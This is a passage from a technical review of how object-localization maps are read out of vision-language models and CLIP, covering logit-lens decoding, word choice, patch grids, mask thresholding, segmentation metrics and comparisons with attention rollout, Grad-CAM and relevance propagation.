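Another option is to translate early vectors into the form that the unembedding matrix takes as input. A tuned lens does this with a small trained network for each layer. He et al. leave the VLM unchanged and train the translator so that its words for each image token match those from the model's final layer. The training needs images but no labels. They tested it on small objects in COCO photographs, counting an object as found if its name or a synonym appeared among the top words of at least one cell overlapping it. The translated vectors found 56–57% of objects from every starting point, including the adapter's output before any language-model layer,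 compared with 58% for the final layer itself. The choice of layer therefore hardly matters with a good translator, though the translator also learns the final layer's errors.

Krojer and colleagues had less success with linear translators, which they trained for four combinations of image encoder and language model. The average share of readable image tokens rose by 1.8 points in one combination and fell in the other three. For OLMo with CLIP, the translators raised the share in early layers but lowered it by 31 to 44 points in the last ones. The two results are hard to compare because He and colleagues used a more flexible, non-linear translator and other VLMs, and needed only one cell per object to give the right word, whereas Krojer and colleagues judged randomly chosen patches. A translator that works for one model may make another model's maps worse.

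### Words that split into several tokens

A language model's vocabulary includes word fragments as well as whole words, so an object's name may span several tokens, and a name such as "hot dog" takes at least two. The logit lens gives each token its own probability, and Jiang and colleagues combine these in two ways. To decide whether an object is present anywhere in the image, they take the highest probability of any of the name's tokens across all patches and layers. For segmentation, they average the probabilities of the name's tokens at each patch.

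Suppose a patch on a hot dog gives "hot" 0.40 and "dog" 0.50, and a patch on a real dog gives them 0.00 and 0.80. The real dog scores higher for "hot dog" under the maximum rule (0.80 against 0.50), and the hot dog scores only slightly higher under the mean rule (0.45 against 0.40). Jiang and colleagues say their method is limited because a token that occurs in many words adds noise to the maps for all of them.

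Averaging over a name's tokens also changes the scale of the map. The probabilities at one layer add up to 1, so the mean over two different tokens can't exceed 1/2, and the mean over three can't exceed 1/3. A threshold that suits "cat" may therefore leave "fire hydrant" with an empty mask. Taking each token's maximum over layers before averaging gives a value at least as high as averaging first, because the tokens can peak at different layers.

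In *iLens*, Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by using only words that the tokenizer encodes as a single token. They reject scoring a longer word by its first piece, because a piece such as "Re" begins many unrelated words. Restricting the vocabulary this way makes the scores easier to interpret, but some objects can be mapped only through a synonym or not at all.

A short word can have several entries in the vocabulary. "dog", "Dog" and "DOG" may be different tokens, and each may have another version that begins with a space. Banayeeanzade and colleagues look up all six forms and add their probabilities. This works because softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the tokens, so the sum is the probability of getting any one of the six. Looking up only one form can produce a faint map for an object that the model represents clearly.

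### Synonyms and more specific words

The largest losses come from patches that decode to a reasonable word other than the chosen word. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 55,988 patches from COCO photographs by counting how often the correct class was among a patch's top three predictions.

| Class | Patches | Correct class in top 3 | Correct class in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toilet | 1,131 | 92.0% | 99.6% |
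| Stop sign | 237 | 85.7% | 89.9% |
| Cat | 2,239 | 57.7% | 66.5% |
| Dining table | 7,403 | 25.4% | 74.9% |
| Cup | 181 | 9.4% | 30.4% |
| Person | 11,528 | 0.5% | 12.6% |
| All 78 classes tested | 55,988 | 32.7% | 52.2% |

The very low result for "person" distorts the total because a fifth of the patches belong to that class. Leaving them out raises the overall top-three figure from 32.7% to about 41%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model represents people with more specific words, such as "doctor", "skier" or "girl", while a toothbrush or a banana has only one common name. Their examples fit this explanation, such as a photograph of men in military uniform in which "man" reaches a probability of 96%.

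Neo and colleagues saw similar substitutions. Patches on a child's face decoded to "look" and "gaz", apparently the start of "gaze". Patches on a switch decoded to the words for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean characters, which an English word list would miss.

The usual remedy is to score a group of words. Banayeeanzade et al. add the probabilities of synonyms, such as "refrigerator" and "fridge", as they do for spelling variants. *Reading Images Like Texts* builds its segmentation maps from a set of keywords. He et al. use synonyms, such as "bag" or "purse" for "handbag", only when the original word matches no cell in the image.

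Each added word raises the score of some background patches as well as the object's, so a longer list is not always better. In one failure that He and colleagues describe, the area around a broom decoded to "branches", "leaves" and "shovel". Adding "shovel" to the list would have found this broom, but it would also have marked every real shovel as a broom. The list should be fixed before anyone compares the maps with the true masks. Otherwise, the person making the maps can keep adding words until the maps match the masks better.

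### Who supplies the word

For segmentation, Jiang and colleagues ask LLaVA to name the object in the image and then make the map for that name. No one has to provide a label, and the name is likely to match what the image tokens decode to. If the model calls an animal a "dog", for example, its image tokens may well decode to "dog" rather than to the breed. But a wrong name produces a map of the wrong thing. The mask's score therefore reflects both naming and localization errors, so it is less directly comparable with the score of a method that receives the true class name.

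The target word can also come from a question. He et al. extract the question's nouns that could refer to visible objects, dropping words such as "color" and "camera" and joining adjacent nouns into phrases such as "fire hydrant". They keep only the top few words for each cell, so a cell scores zero if the target isn't among them. Using the full probabilities would give every cell a nonzero score, because softmax assigns every word a positive probability.

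A user who asks for a map of "zebra" in a picture of a kitchen will therefore get one. If the software stretches the colours to fit the range of values, the map may appear to show something, so a published map should show its numerical scale. If the highest value in the map is low, the object may be absent, but this sign is unreliable. To detect objects that LLaVA had invented in a caption, Jiang and colleagues flagged any mentioned object whose highest probability was below 0.1. In a test on 5,000 images, an object that was present scored higher than an invented one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

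Nouns for objects are the safest choice, as maps for attributes and relations tend to be weaker.

### Why the patches have to stay in place

The last step of the procedure assumes that each image token belongs to a known part of the picture. LLaVA's adapter keeps the patches in order, but the information about each part of the picture also has to stay roughly in place. Neo and colleagues found evidence that it does: replacing the tokens over an object makes the model much worse at identifying that object than replacing random tokens does.

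InstructBLIP's adapter instead uses a small set of learned query vectors, each of which can gather information from every patch through attention. A high probability for "dog" at one of the resulting vectors shows that the image probably contains a dog, but the vector doesn't correspond to a fixed position in the image. Jiang and colleagues could therefore use InstructBLIP to test whether objects were present, but they made their localization maps only with LLaVA. InstructBLIP did better than LLaVA on the presence test, with real objects scoring higher than invented ones 83% of the time.

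Some adapters merge neighbouring patches, which makes the map coarser but still usable. Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vocabulary*, compare three models:

| Model | Image tokens per image | How the grid arises |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 576 | One token for each patch, in a 24 by 24 grid |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 265 on average | One token for each 2 by 2 block of patches; the grid varies with the image |
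| Gemma-3-4B | 256 | A fixed number of tokens for an image of 896 by 896 pixels |

If Gemma's 256 tokens form a 16 by 16 grid, each covers 56 by 56 pixels of the resized image. For Qwen3-VL, the number of rows and columns has to come from the model's preprocessing, because a wide image and a tall one can produce the same number of tokens.

Special tokens and multiple grids can also misalign a map. Some models insert tokens to mark the start or end of an image, and Kitano and colleagues remove these before assigning tokens to regions. One marker left at the start of the sequence would shift every value one cell to the right and move the last value in each row to the start of the next. Other models, including LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, encode both a small version of the whole picture and enlarged tiles. Each has its own grid, so He and colleagues convert the regions they find to pixel positions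 before combining them.

### How a map can work when most patches miss the word

Neo and colleagues measured decoding rates, the share of an object's patches whose top word is the object's name. These rates seem too low for a useful map.

| Model | Images | Object patches with the correct top word | Average best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 170 | 23.7% | 25.7 of 33 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 253 | 6.5% | 25.1 of 29 |

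These rates come from the best layer for each image, which Neo and colleagues could identify only because they had the true outlines. A user without outlines would have to choose a layer without knowing which was best, and would probably get a lower rate.

A map can still work when the decoding rate is low because it compares one word's probability across patches, whereas the decoding rate depends on how words rank at each patch. In the worked example, "the" ranks first at both patches in layer 3, so the decoding rate there is zero. But "dog" is almost three times as probable at the dog patch as at the other (0.237 against 0.087), so any threshold between the two values separates the patches. An even split across a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give each token a probability of 0.00003, so a word that reaches 0.02 is far above that level even if twenty others rank higher.

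Taking the maximum over layers also lets a patch score highly if the word appears at any layer. If the word appears in one patch at layer 20 and in another at layer 28, both score highly in the map. The rate at a single best layer counts both patches only if the word ranks first in each of them at that layer.

A few strong patches could be enough to place a point or a rough box on an object, although they would leave most of a mask empty. An object that covers a sixth of LLaVA's grid, about the size of the objects in these photographs, has about 96 patches, and 23.7% of them is about 23. He and colleagues rely on such scattered matches, grouping neighbouring cells and cutting out the area around them. In their test on small objects, the cut-out areas contained 63–65% of the object's true box on average.

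The decoding rate doesn't measure how often background patches also give the object's name. If 1% of the other 480 patches did, they would add about 5 false matches to the 23 correct ones, and 82% of all matches would lie on the object. If 10% did, there would be 48 false matches, and only about a third of all matches would lie on the object. A rate of 23.7% is therefore compatible with either a good map or a useless one. On a set of ImageNet photographs with masks, Jiang and colleagues found that LLaVA's maps segment about as well as patch-contribution maps from the same CLIP encoder, which suggests that the background usually scores lower than the object in pictures of that kind.

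### Newer models

The low rate for Qwen2-VL-2B could mean that the method suits only LLaVA. Krojer and colleagues tried the logit lens on six existing VLMs, including Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and typically found that 11% to 35% of image tokens were readable, averaged over layers. But their judge accepted any word that fitted the image, so these figures don't measure how often the object's own name appears.

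Banayeeanzade and colleagues come closer by testing models from 2025 and 2026 on the names of COCO objects. They count an object as found at a given layer if its name or a synonym is among the top ten words for at least one image token on it, and then average over layers. They also report the probability of the name, averaged over the object's tokens and over layers. These results can't be compared directly with the 23.7% for LLaVA, because finding an object this way is easier than ranking the exact name first at every patch, but the average includes early layers, where the logit lens works badly.

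The same tests include iLens, the group's own method. The logit lens skips the remaining layers, but iLens runs the image token through them while letting it attend only to itself, so no information can reach it from other patches or the prompt. The attention weight is therefore always 1, and each layer transforms only the token's own content. By default, iLens also reduces the influence of the last fifth of the layers, which tend to push vectors towards predicting the next word.

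| Model | Objects found, logit lens | Objects found, iLens | Mean probability, logit lens | Mean probability, iLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.8% | 77.1% | 2.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.8% | 80.8% | 1.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35.7% | 73.4% | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 57.1% | 87.3% | 6.4% | 22.6% |

Object names are therefore present in the image tokens of newer models, and a weak result from the logit lens is often due to the decoding method. Model size doesn't seem to matter most, since the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 does little better than the 9-billion one with the logit lens and worse with iLens. Results differ more between model families, so a setting that works for InternVL3.5 needs to be checked again on Qwen3-VL.

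iLens could replace the logit lens in the procedure for making a map, because it also gives a probability for every word at every image token. It takes more computation, as each token has to pass through the remaining layers again for every starting layer. Whether it would give better maps is still open. Banayeeanzade and colleagues scored only the tokens on the named objects, and a method that makes "dog" more probable on the dog could also make it more probable on the grass.

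## Turning a map into a mask and scoring it

Researchers judge which of two localization maps is better by comparing both with hand-drawn object outlines. Most comparisons need a mask, so researchers first convert each map's coarse grid of scores into a yes or no for every pixel. How they do this conversion can change the evaluation score as much as a better map would.

### From a grid of scores to a mask

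The first step is to enlarge the grid to the size of the image. Gandelsman and colleagues do this with bilinear interpolation, following Chefer, Gur and Wolf's *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020). Each pixel gets a weighted average of the scores of the four nearest cells, with more weight on the closer ones. A pixel halfway between a cell scoring 0.8 and a neighbour scoring 0.2 gets 0.5, so the map changes smoothly instead of in blocks.

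If the model cropped the photograph, a researcher can crop the annotation in the same way or place the map back on the full photograph. In the second case, any part of the object outside the crop counts as missed.

The pixels that score at or above a threshold form the mask. Scores from different images can have very different ranges, so many researchers first rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 with the formula (s − min)/(max − min). The mask then contains at least one pixel at any threshold up to 1, even when the object is absent.

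There is no standard threshold. Chefer and colleagues use each map's mean, while *LeGrad* (2024) uses 0.5 on the same set of images. *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Bae et al., 2020) proposes percentiles, which depend less on a single extreme score. Jiang and colleagues apply a threshold to their word-probability maps, but they don't explain in the main text how they chose it.

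These rules can disagree on the same map. If four pixels have rescaled scores of 1, 0.45, 0.15 and 0, a threshold at their mean of 0.4 marks two pixels, while a threshold of 0.5 marks one. A threshold at the mean also tends to mark too many pixels when the object is small. If the scores spread evenly around their mean, the mask covers about half the image, so for an object that fills a tenth of it, at least about four-fifths of the mask is background.

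Sometimes no threshold separates an object from its background. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, give the example of a duck on water. Pictures of ducks show water more often than the duck's feet, so a model that learns only from labels for whole images may score water higher than feet. Any threshold low enough to include the feet then includes the water. CLIP also learns from texts about whole images, so its maps can have the same problem.

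### What each measure counts

Suppose a map has 4 by 4 cells and the object fills 4 of them. The mask marks 6 cells, 3 of which belong to the object. It misses 1 object cell, includes 3 background cells and leaves out the other 9 background cells.

Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels with the right label, here (3 + 9)/16 = 0.75. Intersection over union (IoU) excludes pixels that are in neither the mask nor the annotation. For the object it is 3/(3 + 3 + 1) = 3/7, or 0.43. For the background, which this kind of test counts as a class, it is 9/(9 + 3 + 1) = 9/13, or 0.69. The mean of the two is the mIoU, 0.56.

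The same map can give very different results at other thresholds. Suppose the four object cells have the 1st, 2nd, 5th and 8th highest scores. Lowering the threshold then produces these masks, among others:

| Cells marked | Object cells among them | Pixel accuracy | Object IoU | Background IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
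| 6 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |

Three of the masks have a pixel accuracy of 0.75, including the one that marks nothing. Their mIoUs differ, but the empty mask still scores 0.375 because it gets most of the background right. If the object fills a fraction f of the image, an empty mask has an mIoU of (1 − f)/2. For an object that fills a tenth of the image, that is 0.45, so an mIoU of 45% doesn't by itself show that a method found any of the object.

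Average precision scores the map without a fixed threshold. Precision is the share of marked pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the mask marks. The calculation lowers the threshold step by step, multiplies the precision at each step by the increase in recall, and adds up the products. In the example, each object cell raises recall by 1/4, and the precision at those four steps is 1/1, 2/2, 3/5 and 4/8. Average precision is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.5)/4 = 0.775. A map with the same score everywhere would get 0.25, the object's share of the grid.

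Rescaling a single map doesn't change its average precision, because only the order of the scores matters. But Choe and colleagues pool the pixels of all images before computing average precision, so rescaling affects the result, because background pixels in a map with generally high scores can rank above object pixels in another image.

Cumulative IoU (cIoU) divides the sum of the intersections over all images by the sum of the unions, so large objects have more influence. Suppose a large object's mask has an intersection of 300 pixels and a union of 400, and a small object's mask has an intersection of 1 and a union of 10. The cIoU is 301/410 = 0.73, while the average of the two separate IoUs is (0.75 + 0.10)/2 = 0.43. A method that usually misses small objects therefore scores much higher on cIoU than on the average of separate IoUs.

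The pointing game checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, and reports the share of images where it does. The example map passes because its top cell is an object cell. Some versions are more lenient. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of 13 heatmap methods, accepts any point inside the object's bounding box, which can include a lot of background around a bicycle or a giraffe.

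When a researcher thresholds a single map to get a mask, pixel accuracy, IoU, mIoU and cumulative IoU depend on the threshold, but average precision and the pointing game do not. The measures can also rank methods in opposite orders. For photographs of foot ulcers, *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) compares heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to find the activations that matter for an output, and attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers. Grad-CAM scored higher on two localization measures (0.871 against 0.102, and 0.959 against 0.866). But rollout had the higher IoU after thresholding (0.053 against 0.011), though neither method gave a usable mask.

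### ImageNet-Segmentation

Many papers on such maps, including those by Gandelsman and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, report scores on ImageNet-Segmentation. This dataset comes from *ImageNet Auto-Annotation with Segmentation Propagation* (2014), in which Guillaumin, Küttel and Ferrari set out to segment half a million ImageNet photographs of animals and instruments automatically. To check the results, they paid online workers to outline the main object in 10 random images from each of 446 classes. They discarded 184 images without a good outline, leaving 4,276 images from 445 classes.

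Gandelsman and colleagues describe these images as part of ImageNet's validation set, but Guillaumin and colleagues drew them from the much larger ImageNet collection. Some may therefore be in the training data of ImageNet classifiers, which would include their labels but not their outlines.

The annotation in ImageNet-Segmentation separates one main object from everything else, so the test can't measure whether a map distinguishes one object from another. In a photograph of a dog on grass, a map that highlights whatever stands out will score well for "dog", even if it would look the same for "cat". Chefer and colleagues note that attention rollout gives one map per image, whatever the class. In their test on a vision transformer, rollout still reached 55.4% mIoU, compared with 40.8% for Grad-CAM, which does depend on the class. A high score is therefore good evidence that a map separates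 objects from background, but weak evidence that it depends on the chosen word.

A simple extra test is to make a second map for a word that doesn't fit the picture and score it against the same outline. If "cat" segments the dog nearly as well as "dog" does, the word contributes little to the segmentation.

The measure also differs between papers. Guillaumin and colleagues report the IoU of the object alone, whereas later work usually reports mIoU over object and background. Object IoU is normally much lower than mIoU. In one example from Guillaumin and colleagues, a mask with 95% pixel accuracy has an object IoU of 21%.

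### Sets with several objects

COCO has 80 object classes, and many photographs in COCO, Pascal VOC and Pascal Context show more than one class. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, a "dog" map that spreads onto the cat lowers the score for both classes. Bu and Gandelsman chose Pascal Context for this reason, noting that earlier segmentation tests of interpretability methods had mostly used datasets with a single class per image.

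With several classes, each pixel usually gets its best-scoring class, so there is no threshold to choose. If there is a background class, the researcher needs either a threshold below which a pixel counts as background or a list of words for the background. For this reason, published tables often separate results with and without a background class. mIoU averages IoU over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

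Scores on Pascal Context, which has dozens of classes, are not comparable with those on ImageNet-Segmentation, which has two. An empty mask can reach 40% mIoU with two classes, but random labels score close to zero with dozens. A method that scores 26% on Pascal Context may therefore make better maps than one that scores 50% on ImageNet-Segmentation.

Image size also matters. Bu and Gandelsman enlarge each photograph until its shorter side is 512 pixels, then run CLIP on overlapping windows of 384 by 384 pixels. This gives the model more detail than fitting the whole photograph into one window. To make the comparison fair, they reran MaskCLIP with the same windows. This precaution matters whenever a table takes scores from several papers.

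Referring-expression datasets such as RefCOCO are harder still. They pair COCO photographs with phrases that pick out one object among several, such as "the woman on the left", and papers often report cumulative IoU. A map for "woman" isn't enough, because if two women of equal size stand side by side, a mask that covers both perfectly has an IoU of only 0.5 with the right one. These datasets therefore test whether a method can use relations and positions, which per-patch scores for a single word don't express.

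### Hidden tuning and simple baselines

The best evidence that scores can be misleading comes from an older task, weakly supervised object localization, in which a model learns only from labels for whole images and then has to find the object. The standard method, class activation mapping (CAM), builds a map from a classifier's last activations. By 2019, papers had reported large gains over CAM from later methods, such as a rise from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a set of bird photographs.

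Choe and colleagues retested CAM and five later methods under equal conditions. They chose each method's settings using the same few annotated images, separate from the test images, and used final measures that did not depend on a fixed threshold. For ImageNet and CUB, they measured the share of images where the predicted box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box, using each method's best threshold. For OpenImages, which has masks, they used average precision. The table gives averages over three image models.

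| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5% | 68.8% | 59.1% |
| Best of the six methods on each set | 63.8% | 70.8% | 59.5% |
| Blurred spot at the centre of every image | 52.5% | 59.7% | 45.8% |
| Simple model trained on the annotated images | 66.3% | 92.0% | 68.7% |

The reported progress almost disappeared, with the best later method beating CAM by 0.2 points on average over the three sets. The threshold partly explains this. CAM's map for a duck peaks at the face, while two of the later methods spread the high scores over the body. At a fixed threshold, the wider map can give a better box, but when each map has its own best threshold, the boxes are about equally good.

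The other two rows are just as relevant to zero-shot maps. The centred spot uses no model and ignores the image, yet it scores within about 9 to 13 points of CAM. Researchers had been tuning their methods on 5 to 10 annotated images per class, but training a simple segmentation model on those images gave better results. Choe and colleagues point out that zero-shot work can involve the same hidden supervision when researchers use annotations to choose settings.

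A single setting can change a score by more than the difference between two methods. With 100 neuron-head pairs instead of 20,000, Bu and Gandelsman's method drops from 26.2% to 20.0% on Pascal Context, which would put it below MaskCLIP. Readers therefore need to know which images the researchers used to choose the number of pairs.

Reporting each method at its best threshold makes a comparison fairer, but the score is too optimistic for someone who has no annotations. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) makes this objection and adds that automatic rules for setting the threshold underestimate performance. A sensible compromise is to choose the threshold on a separate set of annotated images, state how many there were, and also report average precision. A strictly zero-shot result needs a rule fixed in advance for setting the threshold, as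 it does for choosing the layer or word list.

### Objects in the centre

Photographers tend to put the main object in the middle, which is why a centred spot does so well. ImageNet-Segmentation probably has the same bias because its annotators outlined the main object of each picture, but nobody appears to have published a score for a plain centred box or spot on this set.

The nearest published result comes from Guillaumin and colleagues, who used GrabCut, a method that separates an object from its background mainly by colour. Starting from a window at the centre of each image, it reached 73.4% pixel accuracy and 24.0% object IoU, both averaged over images. Treating these averages as if they were computed over all pixels pooled together gives a rough conversion to mIoU over object and background of about 47%. This is close to some published scores for neural networks, such as the 43.8%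 that Gandelsman and colleagues report for CLIP's raw attention.

A plain box could score higher or lower. If the object is centred and fills a quarter of the image, a centred box that covers it and fills half the image has an object IoU of 0.50 and an mIoU of 0.58, the same as the mask with eight marked cells in the earlier table. Real objects are less regular and often off-centre, so the box's average score would be lower. Anyone with the annotations can compute that average in minutes, and without it, it is hard to judge a claim that a model localizes objects.

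*On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) defines the spot's score on a 224 by 224 pixel image as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance from the centre and σ is 56 pixels. If the threshold can take any value, σ doesn't matter, because a centred region of any given size can be produced by some threshold. But researchers try a limited list of thresholds, so different values of σ give different scores. With one fixed threshold, such as the mean, σ determines the size of the mask and needs to be reported.

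### The limit set by patch size

A map with one score per patch can't follow an object's outline exactly, and how much this lowers IoU depends on the object's size. In LLaVA 1.5's input, patches are 14 pixels wide. For a square object whose edges run through the middle of these patches, the table shows the highest object IoU that any mask made of whole patches can reach.

| Width of the object | Highest possible object IoU |
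|---|---|
| 28 pixels | 0.50 |
| 56 pixels | 0.68 |
| 224 pixels | 0.89 |

In each case, the best mask includes the patches that the object half covers and leaves out the four corner patches, where it covers only a quarter. All three objects could reach an IoU of 1 if their edges lined up with patch boundaries. A low IoU on small objects may therefore come from the grid, even if the model scored every patch correctly. Thin objects such as a leash or a bicycle frame are affected most, because they may not fill half of any patch.

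Bilinear interpolation softens this limit by letting the mask's edge cross a patch, though the edge's position still depends on the scores of neighbouring patches, not on the edge in the photograph. Overlapping windows help more because each patch covers a smaller part of the scene, but the model has to run several times. Wittenmayer and colleagues use AnyUp, a separate network that turns coarse features into a value for every pixel. This sharpens the boundaries, but some of the detail then comes from AnyUp.

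A researcher can find the limit for a particular test by reducing the true masks to the patch grid, enlarging them again and scoring them like any other prediction. A map that scores 60% has little room to improve if the limit is 65%, but a lot if it is 90%.

### Refining the mask with another model

To get a good mask, many researchers pass the map to a segmentation model. A common choice is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023 after training it on about a billion masks. The original SAM takes a point, a box or a rough mask that indicates an object, and returns a detailed outline of that object. Researchers use the localization map to produce this input.

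This largely removes the limit set by patch size, but it also makes the quality of the map harder to judge from the final score. If the highest-scoring patch is on a dog, a point there may be enough for SAM to outline the whole dog, so a map that marks only the dog's nose could get the same score as one that covers the dog completely. A point on a person's shirt, however, may lead SAM to outline just the shirt.

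Guillaumin and colleagues provide older evidence of how refinement changes a comparison. They made rough masks for ImageNet photographs by copying outlines from similar pictures, then refined the masks with GrabCut. To find similar pictures, they matched whole images, random windows, or windows likely to contain an object.

| What they compared | Pixel accuracy before | After | Object IoU before | After |
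|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 72.7% | 75.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% |
| Random windows | 72.1% | 78.5% | 23.9% | 40.0% |
| Likely object windows | 79.2% | 82.5% | 42.1% | 52.0% |

Refinement raised every score, but by very different amounts. Masks from whole images had slightly higher pixel accuracy than masks from random windows before refinement, but clearly lower accuracy afterward. The refined scores therefore do not preserve the ranking of the rough masks or the gaps between them.

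The score after refinement measures the whole system, which suits readers who plan to use all of it. Judging the map itself also requires the score before refinement. A useful control is to prompt SAM with the centre point of every image, because only the improvement over that control can be credited to the map. Calling the result zero-shot also needs a qualification, since SAM was trained on a vast number of masks even if the model that made the map was not.

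## Comparing the maps with attention maps and Grad-CAM

Attention maps and Grad-CAM, the usual alternatives to decoded maps, also give one score per patch, but the scores mean different things. Attention shows where the model read information from, Grad-CAM shows where a change would alter a chosen score, and decoding shows where a researcher can read out a word. In published tests on the same model, decoded maps fit object outlines better than attention maps and Grad-CAM. Some of that advantage may be due to testing against weak versions of the older methods, since a few well-chosen attention heads can locate objects far better than an average over all heads.

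### Raw attention and rollout

In a vision transformer such as CLIP's, a raw attention map shows how strongly the class token attends to each patch in the last layer. Each head has its own attention weights, so researchers usually average them. The calculation doesn't use a class name, so the map is the same for "dog" and "cat".

An attention weight shows how much the class token draws from a patch's value vector, but not whether that vector supports the class, counts against it or is unrelated to it. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of heatmap methods, likewise warns that a token can receive high attention without being important for the predicted class.

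Raw attention also ignores the earlier layers, where patches exchange information. Attention rollout tries to include them. For each layer, it averages the attention weights over the heads and adds the identity matrix I, which stands for the part of each token that the layer passes on unchanged. It then multiplies the results:

rollout = (I + A_L) × … × (I + A₂) × (I + A₁)

Here A₁ is the first layer's averaged attention matrix and A_L is the last layer's. The class token's row of the product gives the map. For example, if the class token gives patch 5 a weight of 0.4 in layer 2, and patch 5 gives patch 2 a weight of 0.5 in layer 1, that route adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to patch 2's score.

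Attention rollout treats the whole network as linear and leaves out the values and the MLPs. Because attention weights are never negative, evidence against a class raises a patch's score instead of lowering it. Chefer and colleagues observed that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed their method for convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of feature maps, each showing how strongly one feature responds at each position. To explain a class score y, Grad-CAM computes the gradient of y with respect to every value in feature map Aₖ. The average over the Z positions is that map's weight:

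wₖ = (1/Z) Σ over positions i of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i)

The score at position i is then max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ(i)). Setting negative values to zero removes regions that lower the class score. Without this step, the maps sometimes covered other objects too.

A vision transformer has no final convolutional layer to supply Grad-CAM's feature maps. Its final patch tokens can't replace them because the classifier uses only the class token, so the gradient at every patch token is zero. Chefer and colleagues instead used the class token's attention in the last layer, treating each head's attention as a feature map.

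Suppose the layer has two heads and a picture has four patches, with a dog in patches 1 and 2 and a cat in patches 3 and 4. For the "dog" score, the average gradient is 2 for head 1 and −1 for head 2. For the "cat" score, it is −1 for head 1 and 2 for head 2.

| Patch | Head 1 attention | Head 2 attention | Average attention | Grad-CAM, "dog" | Grad-CAM, "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0 |
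| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.7 |

For patch 1 and "dog", the calculation is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.9. The average attention is nearly flat because each head attends to a different animal, but Grad-CAM separates the two animals.

For CLIP, this version of Grad-CAM is closely related to the patch-contribution map. Along the direct path from the last attention layer to the image vector, patch i's contribution through head h is its attention weight times g(i, h), which is how well the content that the head takes from the patch matches the text. The gradient of the score with respect to that weight, along the same path, is g(i, h), so multiplying every weight by its own gradient would give the last layer's patch contributions. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the patches first, which loses the information about which patch's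 content matched. If head 1's gradients for "dog" were 4, 0, 2 and 2, patch 2 would contribute nothing through that head, but Grad-CAM would still give it the average gradient of 2 times its attention weight of 0.3, or 0.6.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides credit for a decision among the inputs. It gives the chosen class a relevance of 1 and works backwards, splitting each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they get three quarters and one quarter of the unit's relevance. The total should stay the same all the way back to the image.

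Transformers cause two problems for this procedure. First, residual connections add vectors whose entries can have opposite signs, which can make the shares of relevance very large even though their total is right. For example, if the entries 101 and −100 add up to 1, a relevance of 1 is split into shares of 101 and −100. Second, attention multiplies two matrices that both depend on the input, and passing the full relevance back to both doubles the total. Chefer and colleagues rescale the shares at these steps to keep the total constant and the numbers small.

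Their method then combines relevance with gradients. For each layer, it multiplies the relevance R of every attention weight by that weight's gradient ∇A, keeps the positive products, averages them over the heads and adds the identity matrix:

I + mean over heads of max(0, ∇A · R)

It multiplies these matrices across the layers, as rollout does. The result is a class-specific version of rollout, which can be called gradient-weighted relevance. In a test on an image classifier, using only the last layer gave an mIoU of 59.9%, compared with 62.0% for all the layers, so most of the benefit comes from combining relevance with gradients.

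A simpler variant, partial LRP, stops at the last attention layer and displays the relevance there. In theory, the maps from both LRP and partial LRP depend on the class, but Chefer and colleagues found that the maps hardly change when the class does.

| Map | Changes with the class? | Needs a backward pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention from the class token | No | No |
| Rollout | No | No |
| LRP and partial LRP | Hardly | Yes |
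| Grad-CAM | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | Yes | Yes |
| Patch contributions | Yes | No |
| Word probabilities | Yes | No |

The last column matters to someone who wants maps for many words, because the gradient methods need a separate backward pass for each one.

### Scores on CLIP and other image encoders

Gandelsman and colleagues made all of these maps, except the word probabilities, from CLIP and tested them on ImageNet-Segmentation. Mean average precision (mAP) does not depend on a threshold.

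| Map from CLIP | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch contributions | 75.21% | 54.50% | 81.61% |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 69.21% | 47.47% | 78.29% |
| Grad-CAM | 70.27% | 44.50% | 70.30% |
| Raw attention | 65.67% | 43.83% | 76.05% |
| Partial LRP | 61.49% | 40.71% | 72.29% |
| Rollout | 60.63% | 40.64% | 74.47% |
| LRP | 52.81% | 33.57% | 54.37% |

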